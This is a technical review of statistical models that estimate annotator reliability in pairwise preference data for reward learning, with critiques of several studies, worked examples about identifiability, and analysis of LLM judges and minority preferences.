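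Real methods have to estimate β, but these simulated spammers are easy to detect. If the rewards have a root mean square of 1, the estimated β for a worker who chooses at random in 61 comparisons is centred on zero with a standard error of about 0.18, so that worker is clearly distinguishable from one with β = 1. Real crowds also contain workers who pay attention half the time or answer only five questions. The experiment shows how much rater parameters can help against persistent spammers, which is probably more than they would help in an ordinary unscreened crowd.

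### Where data are sparse

Shejole and colleagues also simulated whole crowds, varying one quantity at a time.

| Quantity varied | Held fixed | Comparisons per rater |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 to 100,000 comparisons | 100 items, 500 raters | 4 to 200 |
| 500 to 8,000 raters | 200 items, 25,000 comparisons | 50 down to 3 |
| 50 to 2,500 items | 1,000 raters, 20,000 comparisons | 20 |

The paper gives 20,000 raters and 1,000 comparisons for the last series. These numbers are almost certainly swapped, since 1,000 comparisons could not connect 2,500 items.

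In one version of these simulations, β ranges from −1 to 1. Bradley–Terry did poorly regardless of the number of comparisons, because adversarial raters, who have negative β, cancel out the reliable ones. The methods with rater parameters scored well, although the unexplained choice of sign discussed earlier makes their scores hard to interpret. They did worse as the number of raters grew and each rater made fewer comparisons. Crowd-BT's scores fell the most, while BoRaEM's stayed fairly stable. All the methods with rater parameters also did worse with more than 1,000 items.

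When β was between 0 and 1, so that no rater was adversarial, the methods with rater parameters were more accurate than Bradley–Terry when there were many comparisons, but all of them were less accurate when there were few. The cause is estimation error rather than a lack of identifiability. The sparsest design with 100 items and 500 raters has 2,000 comparisons, over three times the minimum of 598 that the temperature model requires. But that is only four comparisons per rater, which give very little information about each rater's reliability. Weighting raters by such poor estimates adds noise to the ranking.

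### Finding the best image compressor

Aczel and colleagues tested BBQ on comparisons of image and text generators. In BBQ, each rater either follows Bradley–Terry or guesses. They compared it with Crowd-BT and with a Bayesian version of Bradley–Terry that has no rater parameters. For each set of comparisons, they repeatedly resampled the raters with replacement and recorded how often each method ranked the right item first. They also calculated Kendall's tau for the whole ranking.

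The most informative collection covers 28 image compression methods judged by 112 raters, 50 of whom had passed tests of colour vision, contrast sensitivity and display quality. The reference ranking is the official leaderboard of a 2024 compression contest.

| Raters | Comparisons | Bradley–Terry: right item first | Crowd-BT: right item first | BBQ: right item first | Bradley–Terry: tau | BBQ: tau |
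|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 screened | 2,012 | 98.9% | 97.2% | 99.9% | 0.9211 | 0.9204 |
| 62 unscreened | 2,062 | 23.6% | 32.4% | 61.4% | 0.8371 | 0.8431 |
| All 112 | 4,074 | 75.3% | 85.5% | 99.3% | 0.9205 | 0.9211 |

With the unscreened raters, BBQ found the best method more than twice as often as Bradley–Terry, yet its tau was only 0.006 higher. With 28 items, and therefore 378 pairs, that is about one more pair in the right order. The winner can depend on a single close pair at the top, so a small improvement in the ranking can have a large effect on which method comes first.

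Screening raters worked as well as modelling their reliability. Bradley–Terry on the 50 screened raters and BBQ on all 112 had the same tau, 0.9211, and both nearly always found the best item. Adding the unscreened raters' answers reduced how often Bradley–Terry found the best item from 98.9% to 75.3%. It made little difference to BBQ, even though it doubled the number of comparisons.

Part of BBQ's advantage in finding the best item depends on the prior that the Bradley–Terry model places on the items' strengths, which further weakens the case for rater parameters. Aczel and colleagues varied this prior when they tested BBQ's sensitivity to its own priors. With all 112 raters, raising the prior's shape parameter from 5 to 100 increased Bradley–Terry's success rate from about 77% to at least 99.5%, as high as BBQ's, though its tau fell from 0.924 to about 0.905. In a smaller collection with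 eight items and 40 raters, the same change raised the success rate from about 57% to 72%, still below BBQ's 77%.

A poor model of the raters can also produce a worse ranking than no rater model at all. In HUMAINE, a collection of 105,220 comparisons of language models by 1,977 raters, Crowd-BT put the right language model first in 82.7% of the samples, against 97.4% for Bradley–Terry, which does not model raters, and 98.5% for BBQ. These tests used a Google Research implementation of Crowd-BT that Aczel and colleagues describe as simplified, so the original may not share its failures.

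BBQ had the highest tau in five of the eight comparisons. In four of the eight, the reference was the ranking from the full data set, so tau there measures stability under resampling rather than agreement with an independent ground truth. The paper discloses that two of its three authors worked for Mabyduck, which sells this kind of evaluation and paid for the compression study.

### Rankings, rater parameters and probabilities

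A better ranking does not imply accurate estimates of the raters' reliability. Chen and colleagues measured both in a simulation with 100 items and 100 raters. They divided 4,000 judgements among different numbers of pairs and compared the estimated flip probabilities with the true ones. The table gives the results for λ = 0.1.

| Pairs | Answers per pair | Bradley–Terry accuracy | Crowd-BT accuracy | Correlation of estimated and true η |
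|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 1 | 0.849 | 0.955 | 0.956 |
| 400 | 10 | 0.803 | 0.893 | 0.957 |
| 200 | 20 | 0.745 | 0.793 | 0.972 |

Concentrating the answers on fewer pairs slightly improved the estimates of the raters' reliability but made the ranking much worse. Twenty answers to the same question show which raters tend to be right, but 200 pairs are too few to place 100 items precisely. The correlations are high, but they are unaffected by errors in the overall level of η, which comparisons identify only weakly.

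Real data rarely include the raters' true reliability. On the reading data, Crowd-BT gave about half of the workers an η of 1, but a crowd in which nobody ever flips an answer could produce much the same share. Suppose a worker who never flips judges 20 pairs, each with a reward gap of 1. Even if the analyst knows the gap, the estimate of η is exactly 1 only 54% of the time and lower otherwise.

Aczel and colleagues check BBQ's quality scores against how often each rater agrees with the final ranking. The correlation is 0.55 for screened raters and 0.72 for unscreened raters. BBQ fits the ranking and the quality scores to the same answers, so a positive correlation is almost inevitable and would appear even if the majority were wrong.

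If a model's choice probabilities are calibrated, a rater prefers i to j in about 80% of the cases where the model assigns that choice an 80% probability. Accuracy and tau can't be used to test calibration, because doubling every β makes all the probabilities more extreme without changing the ranking. The analyst can check calibration on comparisons held out from fitting, without knowing the true order or the raters' reliability.

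Xie and colleagues use "calibrate" to mean adjusting scores to fit a ranking, whereas Aczel and colleagues use "well calibrated" to describe BBQ's uncertainty estimates. They base this on a simulation with two equally good items, in which BBQ wrongly declared a difference in slightly under 1% of trials at the 99% level. Every rater is equally likely to choose either item when the two are equally good, so the simulation could not test whether BBQ correctly predicts the choices of good and bad raters.

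The next table shows what each study compared with its estimates. None of these results tests the choice probabilities.

| Study and data | Check on the ranking | Check on the rater parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, reading data | true reading levels | none |
| Chen and colleagues, simulations | true order | true flip probabilities |
| Shejole and colleagues, both real data sets | true ages and reading levels | none |
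| Shejole and colleagues, simulations | true order | none, although the true β are known |
| Aczel and colleagues, eight comparisons | leaderboard or full-data ranking | agreement with the fitted ranking |
| Xie and colleagues, reading data | true reading levels | none |

A model can rank items better without scoring them more accurately. In Xie and colleagues' results, the temperature model has a higher tau than Bradley–Terry (0.375 against 0.340), but its scores have a larger mean squared error against the true reading levels (8.66 against 7.76). This error also depends on the scale of the scores, which the comparisons do not determine.

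Yamagata and colleagues instead looked at how well an agent acts when it uses the learned utilities as rewards. In their experiment, the trainers' feedback serves as advice about actions. Yamagata and colleagues report better performance from estimating the trainers' rationality jointly than from assuming that all trainers are equally rational.

### When the extra parameters pay

Xie and colleagues state a theorem in favour of rater parameters that cannot be true in general. They claim that in large samples, the temperature model always gives less variable reward estimates than a model with equal raters if the raters differ at all. But if every rater has β = 1, the simpler model is correct, and estimating additional parameters cannot reduce the variance of the reward estimates. When raters judge different pairs, it usually increases the variance, and a tiny difference between raters cannot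 suddenly reverse that. The theorem also doesn't cover the strongest argument for rater parameters, which is that pooling can bias the rewards.

How much data the parameters need depends on how much the raters differ. Suppose that the analyst weights each answer by the rater's estimated β, and that the estimates have an average squared error of v. For close pairs, this beats equal weights if

v < (mean of β²) × (variance of β) / (mean of β)².

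The table applies this condition to four crowds, for randomly drawn pairs and normally distributed rewards with a root mean square of 1.

| Crowd | Information that equal weights retain | Comparisons per rater to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 10% random choosers, the rest at β = 1 | 90% | 47 |
| β spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 75% | 27 |
| 44% random choosers, the rest at β = 1 | 56% | 8 |
| 10% reversing raters, the rest at β = 1 | 64% | 9 |

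These thresholds are approximate and probably too low, because the calculation ignores that the same answers determine both the weights and the rewards. But they fit the simulations by Shejole and colleagues, where Bradley–Terry does better on sparse data only if there are no adversaries. The extra parameters become worthwhile with much less data when a few annotators are adversaries than when the same number choose at random. Modelling reliability still improves the ranking on the reading data, which have only 19 comparisons per worker. This suggests that those workers differ more in reliability than the most uniform crowds in the table.

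A suitable prior reduces the risk when data are sparse. For raters with similar numbers of comparisons, BoRaEM's zero-centred prior shrinks all the estimates by a similar factor, so their relative weights stay almost as noisy as before. BBQ's default prior pulls each rater toward a quality of about 0.9, so the weights are more equal when there is little evidence. This fits Aczel and colleagues' finding that BBQ performs about as well as Bradley–Terry when raters or comparisons per rater are few, and outperforms it at finding the best item as either number grows.

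## What changes when the items are language-model responses?

In the face-age and reading-difficulty data, each item appeared in about 50 comparisons. A language-model response often appears in only one, judged by only one person. The reward also has to cover responses that nobody has judged, because a language model in training keeps producing new ones. Developers therefore fit a reward model, a function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains, they usually take a pretrained language model, remove its output layer and add one that returns a single number. The network summarises the prompt and response in d features, written φ, and the new layer gives each feature a weight:

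r(prompt, response) = θ · φ = θ₁φ₁ + … + θ_dφ_d.

The smallest GPT-2 has 768 such features, and the version of LLaMA with 7 billion parameters has 4,096.

### Why single judgements are not enough

If every response has its own free score and no two raters see the same response, nothing links the raters' scales. Even if each rater repeated every comparison until the analyst knew its log-odds exactly, the data would determine only the product of rater k's reliability, β_k, and each score gap that rater judged. The analyst therefore couldn't tell which raters are more reliable or compare gaps judged by different raters.

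With one judgement per pair, even the products of reliability and reward gap cannot be estimated. The likelihood is highest when every reward gap is infinite in favour of the chosen response, so every rater, even a spammer, agrees perfectly with the fitted rewards.

Features help because they make the reward of one response informative about the rewards of others. Under the model, if accuracy raises the reward in one pair, it does so in all pairs.

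### Counting dimensions instead of items

Let z be the difference between the features of the two responses in a pair. In the temperature model, rater k's log-odds ℓ for the pair are β_k(θ · z). Dividing by β_k gives

θ · z = (1/β_k) · ℓ,

which is linear in the d weights and the m reciprocals 1/β_k. Features that depend only on the prompt cancel in z, so d counts only the directions in which compared responses differ. Because of the scale symmetry, the system has at most d + m − 1 independent equations.

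Some of a rater's comparisons add no new equation. If one feature difference is the sum of two others, its log-odds are the sum of theirs. Rater k therefore supplies d_k independent equations, where d_k is the dimension of the space that the rater's feature differences span. Identification requires

d₁ + d₂ + … + d_m ≥ d + m − 1.

Like the count for separate items, this condition is necessary but not sufficient, and it leaves out spammers. If every response has its own score and no two raters share a response, the d_k add up to exactly d, which is m − 1 too few. The missing equations would give the ratios between the raters' β values.

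For example, two raters might judge responses on the same two features, accuracy and clarity, but share neither a response nor a prompt. Rater A judges two pairs, preferring a response that is one unit more accurate at log-odds of 2 and one that is one unit clearer at log-odds of 1. Rater B judges one pair and prefers the response that is one unit better on both features at log-odds of 0.75. Together they supply the 2 + 1 = 3 equations required. Rater A's log-odds for B's pair would be 2 + 1 = 3, so A's β is four times B's.

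This conclusion can be wrong if the features omit something that affects the annotators' choices. Suppose that B is just as reliable as A, but the worse response in B's pair is more polite, and politeness is not among the features. If politeness reduces B's log-odds by 2.25, they are again 0.75. The model can't represent politeness, so it attributes the reduction to lower reliability in B.

The count is easy to meet. With 4,096 features and 20 linearly independent feature differences per rater, 216 raters are enough. But the count assumes exact choice probabilities, and single judgements are much less informative. If all the answers are coin tosses and the feature differences have no special structure, there is an even chance that some choice of weights reproduces the first 2d answers, which is 8,192 answers with 4,096 features. If such weights exist, the spammers who gave those answers would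 look perfectly reliable.

### Features that the network learns

The derivation treats the features as known. In practice, developers often train the whole network on the comparisons, so the features adapt to them.

Suppose that rater A judges only answers to coding questions and rater B only answers to medical ones. If there are two features, whose weights are the same in both subjects, the raters' comparisons give up to four equations, and three are needed. But a flexible network can recognise a prompt's subject and, in effect, use separate weights for each. With four weights, five equations are needed, and the comparisons still give at most four. The network can then double the rewards of all medical answers and halve B's β without changing any choice probability, so the ratio of A's β to B's that it reports will depend on the starting weights, the penalties and when training stops.

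Assigning prompts to raters at random makes it much harder for a flexible reward model to fit different raters with different functions, because the text is then little guide to who judged it. With enough data, every rater covers the same range of prompts and responses, so the model has to explain all their answers with the same function. Random assignment is impossible when people write their own prompts, as on Chatbot Arena. Having all raters judge a small common set of pairs is safer, because it links the raters without relying on features.

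### Overlap in public preference data

An analyst can estimate individual reliability only if a data set shows which answers came from the same person. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) uses PRISM, a collection of conversations with language models, partly because it gives every participant a stable identifier. An early release of Chatbot Arena data also has voter identifiers, according to Liu and colleagues, who used it to test their arena model, am-ELO. The PRISM comparisons in the table come from *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025), which constructed them from the first turn of each conversation.

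| | PRISM | Chatbot Arena, April–June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | 1,500 people in 75 countries | 13,000 IP addresses |
| Comparisons | 42,306 | 33,000 |
| Average per rater | 28 | 2.5 |
| Original judgement | score from 0 to 100 | vote, with ties allowed |

In both collections, people judge answers to their own questions, so different raters rarely see the same response. If each response had its own free score, the comparisons in either collection could not link the raters. Liu, Lu and Sun use 2,048 features, so estimating a separate β for each of the 1,500 PRISM participants would require at least 3,547 independent equations. PRISM probably supplies several times that many, although fewer than its number of pairs, because four responses to one prompt form six pairs but only three independent feature differences.

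The PRISM pairs are also less independent than they appear, because participants scored the responses and the analyst then counted the higher-scoring one in each pair as preferred. Preferences derived from scores can't form a cycle, so even a participant who assigned scores at random would look consistent within each prompt. The number of pairs also depends on the analyst's choices. Raj's reward model, for example, uses 26,876 pairs from 1,391 participants.

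The main problem with the Chatbot Arena data is the small number of votes per person. Liu and colleagues kept only voters with at least 50 votes, which left 42 voters and 4,321 votes, 13% of the total. Those votes are enough to study reliability among frequent voters, but not among the occasional visitors who cast most of the votes.

### Predicting rationality from a rater's profile

Liu, Lu and Sun avoid estimating a separate β for each person. They predict it from a profile x, which covers age, education, location, English fluency and familiarity with language models, among other characteristics:

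β(x) = ψ₀(x) + γ · ψ(x).

Here ψ₀ and ψ are known functions of the profile, and the vector γ contains the unknown coefficients. Two raters with the same profile have the same β, so the model can use answers from raters who judged very few pairs and can predict the β of a new rater.

Liu, Lu and Sun fix the coefficient of ψ₀ at 1 to remove the scale symmetry. This distinguishes the reward weights from the rationality coefficients only if ψ₀ is not a weighted sum of the functions in ψ, since γ could otherwise absorb any change of scale. They say that a nonzero ψ₀ is enough, but their later assumption about the information matrix rules out such a weighted sum.

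In the PRISM analysis, ψ₀ is the first component of the profile, but the paper does not say what it is. If it is the constant 1, a rater in the baseline category for every attribute has β = 1, and the coefficients measure differences from that rater. If it marks membership of a group, the model assumes that membership raises β. If the group's β is actually 0.9 and everyone else's is 1, the true coefficient is −0.1, and rescaling it to 1 reverses every reward and makes every rater adversarial.

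The theory rests on five assumptions:

1. The reward is linear in known features, and both features and weights are bounded.
2. Rationality is linear in known functions of the profile, with one coefficient fixed.
3. The feature differences and the profiles vary enough in every direction.
4. The interaction between θ and γ in the likelihood is weak compared with the information about each.
5. Information about θ remains after allowing for the uncertainty in γ.

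The algorithm alternates gradient steps on θ and γ. If the first four assumptions hold and it starts close enough to the true parameters, its squared error after T rounds has a bound of the form ρᵀb² + C/n, where n is the number of comparisons, b bounds the initial error and ρ is less than 1. The first term shrinks with every round, and the second with more data. Because the fixed coefficient sets the scale, this result avoids the flat direction that undermined the theorem of Jin and colleagues. However, the paper's update formulas omit ψ₀, presumably by mistake, since a program that followed them literally would have no fixed scale.

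Under the fifth assumption, the estimates are approximately normal in large samples, which gives confidence intervals for rewards and rationality coefficients. In simulations with three reward weights and two rationality coefficients, the 95% intervals for these parameters contained the true values 94.8% to 95.8% of the time. For the rewards of individual responses, coverage was 91.7% to 95.3%.

### What the profiles explain in PRISM

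For PRISM, Liu, Lu and Sun took the features from a fixed language model, OPT-1.3B, and estimated the reward and the rationality coefficients together. The table shows some of their results.

| Characteristic | Coefficient | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Age 55–64 | 0.283 | 0.277 to 0.289 |
| Somewhat familiar with language models | 0.203 | 0.196 to 0.210 |
| Lives in the United States | 0.158 | 0.149 to 0.167 |
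| Male | 0.053 | 0.050 to 0.057 |
| Fluent English | 0.009 | 0.004 to 0.014 |
| Unsure about direct use of language models | −0.079 | −0.087 to −0.070 |

They conclude that people differ significantly in rationality, but their intervals are implausibly narrow. By the formula in the section on overlap, about 230 judgements give a standard error of 10% of β at best, and even 42,306 ideal judgements could not reduce it below 0.7%. The interval for men implies a standard error of about 0.002, which is possible only if typical values of β are below about 0.25. Yet the coefficients in the paper add up to 0.86 for some profiles, and the PRISM pairs are far from ideal.

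The intervals also treat the 42,306 pairs as independent, although they come from only 1,500 people. If individuals' β values varied around the profile's prediction with a standard deviation of 0.3, a comparison of 750 men with 750 women would have a standard error of about 0.015, however many pairs each person judged.

Raj's results cast further doubt on using profiles in place of individual parameters. He tested whether six characteristics of PRISM participants explained how their scores related to a reward model's output. After correction for multiple tests, only gender had a detectable effect, and it explained less than 2% of the variation in one of the two parameters.

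The intervals for differences in reward, by contrast, are probably too wide. To compare two responses, Liu, Lu and Sun add the variances of their estimated rewards, reasoning that the responses come from different language models. But both estimates use the same θ, so their errors are correlated. Two identical responses have a reward difference of exactly zero, yet this method still gives an interval of positive width. When they compared two language models this way on 805 prompts, counting a win only if the interval excluded zero, one model had just six more wins than the other.

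Another experiment uses the confidence intervals to choose among several responses to the same prompt. Its "pessimistic" rule picks the response with the highest lower confidence limit rather than the highest estimated reward. A separate reward model, used as the judge, scored the pessimistic choices higher on average in 17 of 20 comparisons. In the basic version of the rule, the gain was between 0.7% and 2.2%. The experiment does not test the rationality model, because an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit also provides confidence limits and was not included for comparison.

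### Adjusting each rater's scores

Raj estimates two parameters for every PRISM participant but uses their scores instead of comparisons. He first trains one reward model on everyone's pooled preferences. He then relates each person's scores to its output by a straight line:

score = slope × reward + offset + noise.

Many participants gave too few scores to fit a reliable line for each person separately, so PEBS uses the partial pooling described earlier to shrink each slope and offset toward the population average. The weight on a person's own estimate is τ²/(τ² + V), where τ² is the variance of the true values across people and V is the sampling variance of that person's estimate. If τ² and V are equal, the pooled estimate is halfway between the person's own estimate and the population average.

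The next table gives the typical error, in points out of 100, when Raj predicted scores he had held out from fitting the lines.

| Adjustment | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|
| None | 27.13 |
| One line for everyone | 25.52 |
| A separate line for each person | 23.73 |
| Separate lines with shrinkage | 23.33 |

PEBS reduces the error by 8.58% relative to using a single line for everyone, and by 7.55% when predicting later scores from earlier ones. It helps when each person has given at least about five scores, but does worse than the single line with about three.

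Most of the improvement has little to do with reliability. Shrinking only the offsets reduces the error by 7.46%, while shrinking only the slopes reduces it by 0.74%. An offset is a person's general tendency to give high or low scores, and it cancels when the same person compares two responses. The slope also differs from β, because if a person picks the response they score higher, their reliability depends on the slope divided by the noise. Someone who spreads their scores widely may also be very erratic.

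A line with a positive slope never changes the order of two responses, so the accuracy on pairs stays at 68.34% with or without PEBS. The Bradley–Terry loss also depends on the size of the gaps, and it falls by 5.7% on average, although the change for the median pair is close to zero. Raj attributes the drop to a minority of people with unusual offsets, but offsets cancel in that loss too, so differences in slope are the more likely cause.

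PEBS also leaves the shared reward model unchanged. If pooling unreliable and reliable participants has distorted the reward, the individual lines can't restore the correct order. The method doesn't suit data without numerical scores either. On four sets of scores, a formula predicted the gain to within 0.2 percentage points. On MultiPref, where people gave ordered preferences, the same formula predicted a gain of 17.96%, but the actual gain was 0.47%.

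### Reliability of arena voters

An analyst can restore overlap by treating the language model that wrote each response as the item, so that all voters judge the same small set of items. The 42 frequent voters in the study by Liu and colleagues compared 20 language models, with about 23 votes for each of the 190 pairs. With that many voters and language models, the temperature model needs only 60 independent comparisons.

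This choice changes the meaning of β. A weaker language model sometimes writes the better answer, and a perfectly careful voter will prefer it. The voter's β therefore depends on how much the quality of the models' answers varies between questions, as well as on the voter's care. A voter whose questions are easy for all the models will have a low β, because the stronger models rarely give better answers to them.

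Liu and colleagues report that adding voter parameters reduced the squared error in predicting votes from 0.1234 to 0.1208. This gain is small, since the reported spread of each figure is about 0.003. The reflection symmetry also appeared in their experiment. When the program started from five random points with no restriction on the parameters, two runs produced one ranking and three produced its reverse. Requiring the voters' parameters to sum to 1, which assumes that most voters are responsible, made the rankings consistent.

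They then altered the votes of some voters to test whether am-ELO would detect those voters. With zero as the cutoff for β, it achieved a detection score of about 90%. These "random" voters are easier to detect than voters who actually choose at random, because half of their decisive votes were changed to ties and the other half to votes for the opposite model. This pushes their β below zero, whereas the β of a voter who chooses at random would be close to zero and could fall on either side.

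### Reliability of language-model judges

Language models can also act as the raters, or judges. They are cheap enough to compare the same responses many times, so the analyst can create as much overlap as needed. Xu and colleagues estimated a β for each of ten judges on the Chatbot Arena data. Their ranking of 20 chatbots had a rank correlation of 0.9955 with a ranking based on human votes, compared with 0.9699 for the ordinary Bradley–Terry fit. The higher figure corresponds to three swaps of neighbouring chatbots between the two rankings.

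They also point out that their model ranks GPT-4 first, while the ordinary fit ranks it third. But GPT-4's lead over the next chatbot is 0.003, and each confidence interval extends about 0.21 on either side of the estimate, so the data hardly distinguish the two chatbots. In another test, with six weak judges and two strong ones, estimating β raised the rank correlation with a reference ranking from 0.832 to 0.921. The reference ranking came from their own model fitted to the full data, which gives their method an advantage.

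Judges can also report a probability instead of a choice. A single probability gives log-odds directly, which a single choice cannot do. In *Who can we trust?*, Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026) first average each judge's probabilities over the two orders of presentation to remove any position preference. They then use the averages in a model called BT-σ, which divides the gap by a parameter σ_k for each judge, so 1/σ_k plays the role of β_k.

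However, this mixes up reliability with confidence. Suppose two judges always favour the better of two responses, but one reports a probability of 95% and the other 60%. Their log-odds are 2.94 and 0.41, so the model assigns the first judge about seven times the reliability of the second, even though neither makes a mistake.

Qian and colleagues report that BT-σ consistently outperforms averaging the judges' probabilities, and that its parameters correlate strongly with how rarely a judge's preferences form cycles. But a judge that always prefers the longer response never produces a cycle, so the absence of cycles does not guarantee that a judge is correct. They also say that σ_k is uninformative when judges report only choices. This is true for a single judge, but with several judges the ratios between their σ_k values are informative.

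### Errors that judges share

These models assume that the judges' errors are independent given the rewards and the judges' parameters. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and leave shared errors to future work. It is hard to defend for judges that have similar training data or come from the same model family.

The assumption that judges err independently also fails if the items are language models and all judges see the same answers. When a generally weak model happens to write a good answer, every competent judge will prefer it, and their votes will look like simultaneous errors. If the correlation between any two judges' votes on a prompt is 0.3, then 18 votes on that prompt contain as much information as 18/(1 + 17 × 0.3), or about 3, independent votes. Confidence intervals computed as if all 18 were independent are about 2.5 times too narrow. Resampling whole prompts instead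 of individual votes corrects for this because it keeps the votes on each prompt together.

A bias that judges share across prompts is more serious, because it changes the reward itself. Suppose two judges favour accurate responses and three favour long ones, regardless of accuracy. Each judge gives a response a private score of 0.1 if it has the favoured property and −0.1 if not. When score differences are this small, fitting the temperature model amounts to finding the single set of rewards that best fits the log-odds of all five judges.

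| Response | Pooled reward | Reward with a β for each judge |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate and long | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Inaccurate and long | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Accurate and short | −0.02 | −0.10 |
| Inaccurate and short | −0.10 | −0.10 |

The best fit gives β = 1 to the three judges who favour length and β = 0 to the two who recognise accuracy. This classes those two as spammers and removes accuracy from the reward. The pooled fit gives length too much weight, but it still scores an accurate response above an inaccurate one of the same length. Estimating reliability makes the result worse here because the model attributes the three judges' agreement to skill.

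Xu and colleagues recommend panels that span several model families. This helps if the families have different biases, but a preference common to all the judges would still look like part of the reward. *Heterogeneous Judge-Aware Ranking with Sensitivity, Disagreement, and Confidence* adds terms for disagreement shared by groups of judges, which could separate length from accuracy in the example. But its consensus is the average over all judges, so it can't detect a bias they all share. Finding one requires outside evidence, such as human judgements of pairs in which the better response is the shorter one.

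## What do the parameters measure if raters do not share one reward?

The models described so far treat disagreement between raters as error about a reward they all share. But two careful raters may disagree because they want different things. A shared-reward model has no parameter for this difference, so β or η absorbs it, and raters who sincerely hold a minority preference can look adversarial or careless.

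### A minority that values detail

Suppose ten raters compare a short and a long answer to each of many questions. Seven value brevity and always choose the short answer. The other three value detail and always choose the long one. None of them makes a mistake by their own standards.

If the analyst assumes that most raters are reliable, a shared-reward fit gives short answers the higher reward. It gives the seven raters who prefer them a positive β and the three who prefer long ones a negative β. In the flip model, the seven get η = 1 and the three get η = 0. In Shejole and colleagues' terms, the three are adversarial workers. The fit reproduces every rater's choices, so the analyst can't tell from its accuracy that the raters have different preferences.

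The fit also reverses the minority's answers, so each of their votes for a long answer raises the reward of short ones. The next table shows how the fit changes as more raters who value detail join.

| Prefer short / prefer long | Pooled Bradley–Terry gap, short minus long | Answers that count in favour of short, with rater parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 7 / 3 | 0.85 | all |
| 7 / 6 | 0.15 | all |
| 7 / 8 | −0.13 | none |

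The pooled gap shrinks as raters' opinions become more divided. With rater parameters, adding the three raters in the second row strengthens the estimated preference for short answers, even though all three prefer long ones. Adding two more raters reverses the result.

If the minority's criterion is unrelated to length, its members look like spammers, as did the language-model judges who recognised accuracy in the earlier example. Suppose the three raters want specific facts, and the short and long answers are equally likely to contain more of them. The raters then choose the short answer half the time, so the model gives their answers no weight instead of reversing them.

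Most real differences in taste lie between these cases. The next table gives the minority's β as a multiple of the majority's when 30% of raters hold a different reward. It assumes that all raters judge the same close pairs and that both groups' rewards are equally spread out.

| Correlation between the two groups' rewards | Minority's β relative to the majority's |
|---|---|
| −1 | −1 |
| −0.5 | −0.69 |
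| 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 1 |

All these raters are equally consistent, so the differences in β come entirely from differences in taste.

### When a departure from the consensus is an error

The shared-reward model is easiest to defend when the question has an answer that doesn't depend on the raters. In the face-comparison data, one person is older than the other. A rater who usually picks the younger face is wrong, whatever the reason, so it makes sense to reverse that rater's answers. If the other raters share a misconception, the model can still give a low β to an expert who disagrees with them, but checking the answers against birth dates can reveal the mistake.

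No such record exists for questions of taste or values, so reliability there means agreement with the fitted consensus, and a "reliable" rater is a typical one. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) fits a scale to preference data but does not assume that the scale recovers annotation noise, because disagreement can reflect unclear instructions or legitimate differences in preference.

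What counts as an error also depends on why the developer asked the raters. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for human judgements in training language models: extension, evidence and authority. Under extension, raters apply the designers' judgement, so departing from it is an error even on a matter of taste, and gold pairs that the designers have answered can measure reliability. Under evidence, raters help to establish facts, so it makes sense to give accurate raters more weight. But if raters have authority over the outcome, reversing a dissenter's answers amounts to counting that person's vote for the other side.

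When one answer contains an arithmetic mistake and the other has an unfriendly tone, a rater's choice can depend on both their skill at spotting mistakes and their taste in tone. A single β per rater combines the two.

### Expertise that varies by subject

Raters who do share a reward may still know more about some subjects than others. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, gave this difficulty its name. They replace the rater's constant β_k with a function of the comparison:

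P(k prefers i to j) = σ(β_k(i, j)(r_i − r_j)).

The expertise problem is to choose both the comparisons and the raters, whom they call teachers, without knowing these functions.

For example, a doctor might have β = 2 on medical answers and β = 0.2 on programming answers. If the reward gap is always 1 and half the pairs are medical, the doctor chooses correctly 88% of the time on medicine and 55% on programming. The best single β is 0.92, which predicts 72% accuracy on both. The model therefore gives the doctor's medical answers too little weight and the programming answers too much. A programmer with the opposite expertise would get the same β. On close pairs, weighting the two raters equally retains only about 60% of the information available with separate weights for each subject.

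Daniels-Koch and Freedman tested how much knowledge of expertise could help. Four simulated teachers, each with a different specialism, compared stretches of behaviour by a simulated robot, and the PEBBLE algorithm learned a reward from their answers. In a walking task, choosing teachers at random gave an average final score of 259 over five runs, while always asking the most expert teacher gave 890. In a pole-balancing task, the scores were 396 and 756, but they varied so much between runs that the difference is less than two standard errors. The program was given every teacher's true β function, so the experiment doesn't show whether those functions can be learned from comparisons.

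Some comparisons fell outside every teacher's specialism. Daniels-Koch and Freedman tried to avoid these by choosing pairs of similar behaviours, which a single specialist is more likely to understand. This raised the walking score to 950 but lowered the balancing score to 580, possibly because pairs of similar behaviours are uninformative.

Letting β vary by subject also gives each subject its own arbitrary reward scale if no comparison crosses subjects. The analyst can still learn that the doctor's β is ten times the programmer's on medicine and a tenth of the programmer's on programming. But to learn whether the doctor's β is higher on medicine than on programming, the analyst has to assume that some rater is equally reliable in both subjects.

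In later work, Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues (*Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, 2026) model differences between teachers when learning the reward must be balanced against acting on it. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) treats bias as depending on the context and the particular response, so β can differ between two answers by the same person. A single choice can't determine its own β, so this approach needs information from outside the comparisons.

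### Checks on the shared reward

An analyst can look for signs that low reliability has a cause other than noise. The table shows what to expect from four kinds of rater whose estimated β is low or negative.

| Check | Data needed | Spammer | Unrelated criterion | Opposite taste | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One factor explains the rater's log-odds on all pairs | shared pairs, preferably repeated | yes | no | yes | no |
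| β is stable across subjects and gap sizes | many answers per rater | yes | sometimes | yes | no |
| Similar raters agree with each other | shared pairs | half the time | mostly | mostly | mostly, within the specialism |
| The rater repeats earlier answers | repeated pairs | half the time | mostly | mostly | mostly, within the specialism |

A deliberate adversary would produce the same results as a rater with the opposite taste, so these checks can't separate the two.

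**One factor.** The direct test described earlier, whether two raters' log-odds keep the same ratio across pairs, requires each rater to judge the same pairs many times. A weaker test needs only one answer per rater on each shared pair. Let c_AB be the rate at which raters A and B agree minus the rate at which they disagree. If every two raters share the same mix of pairs, the flip and Dawid–Skene models imply, for any four raters, that

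c_AB · c_CD = c_AC · c_BD.

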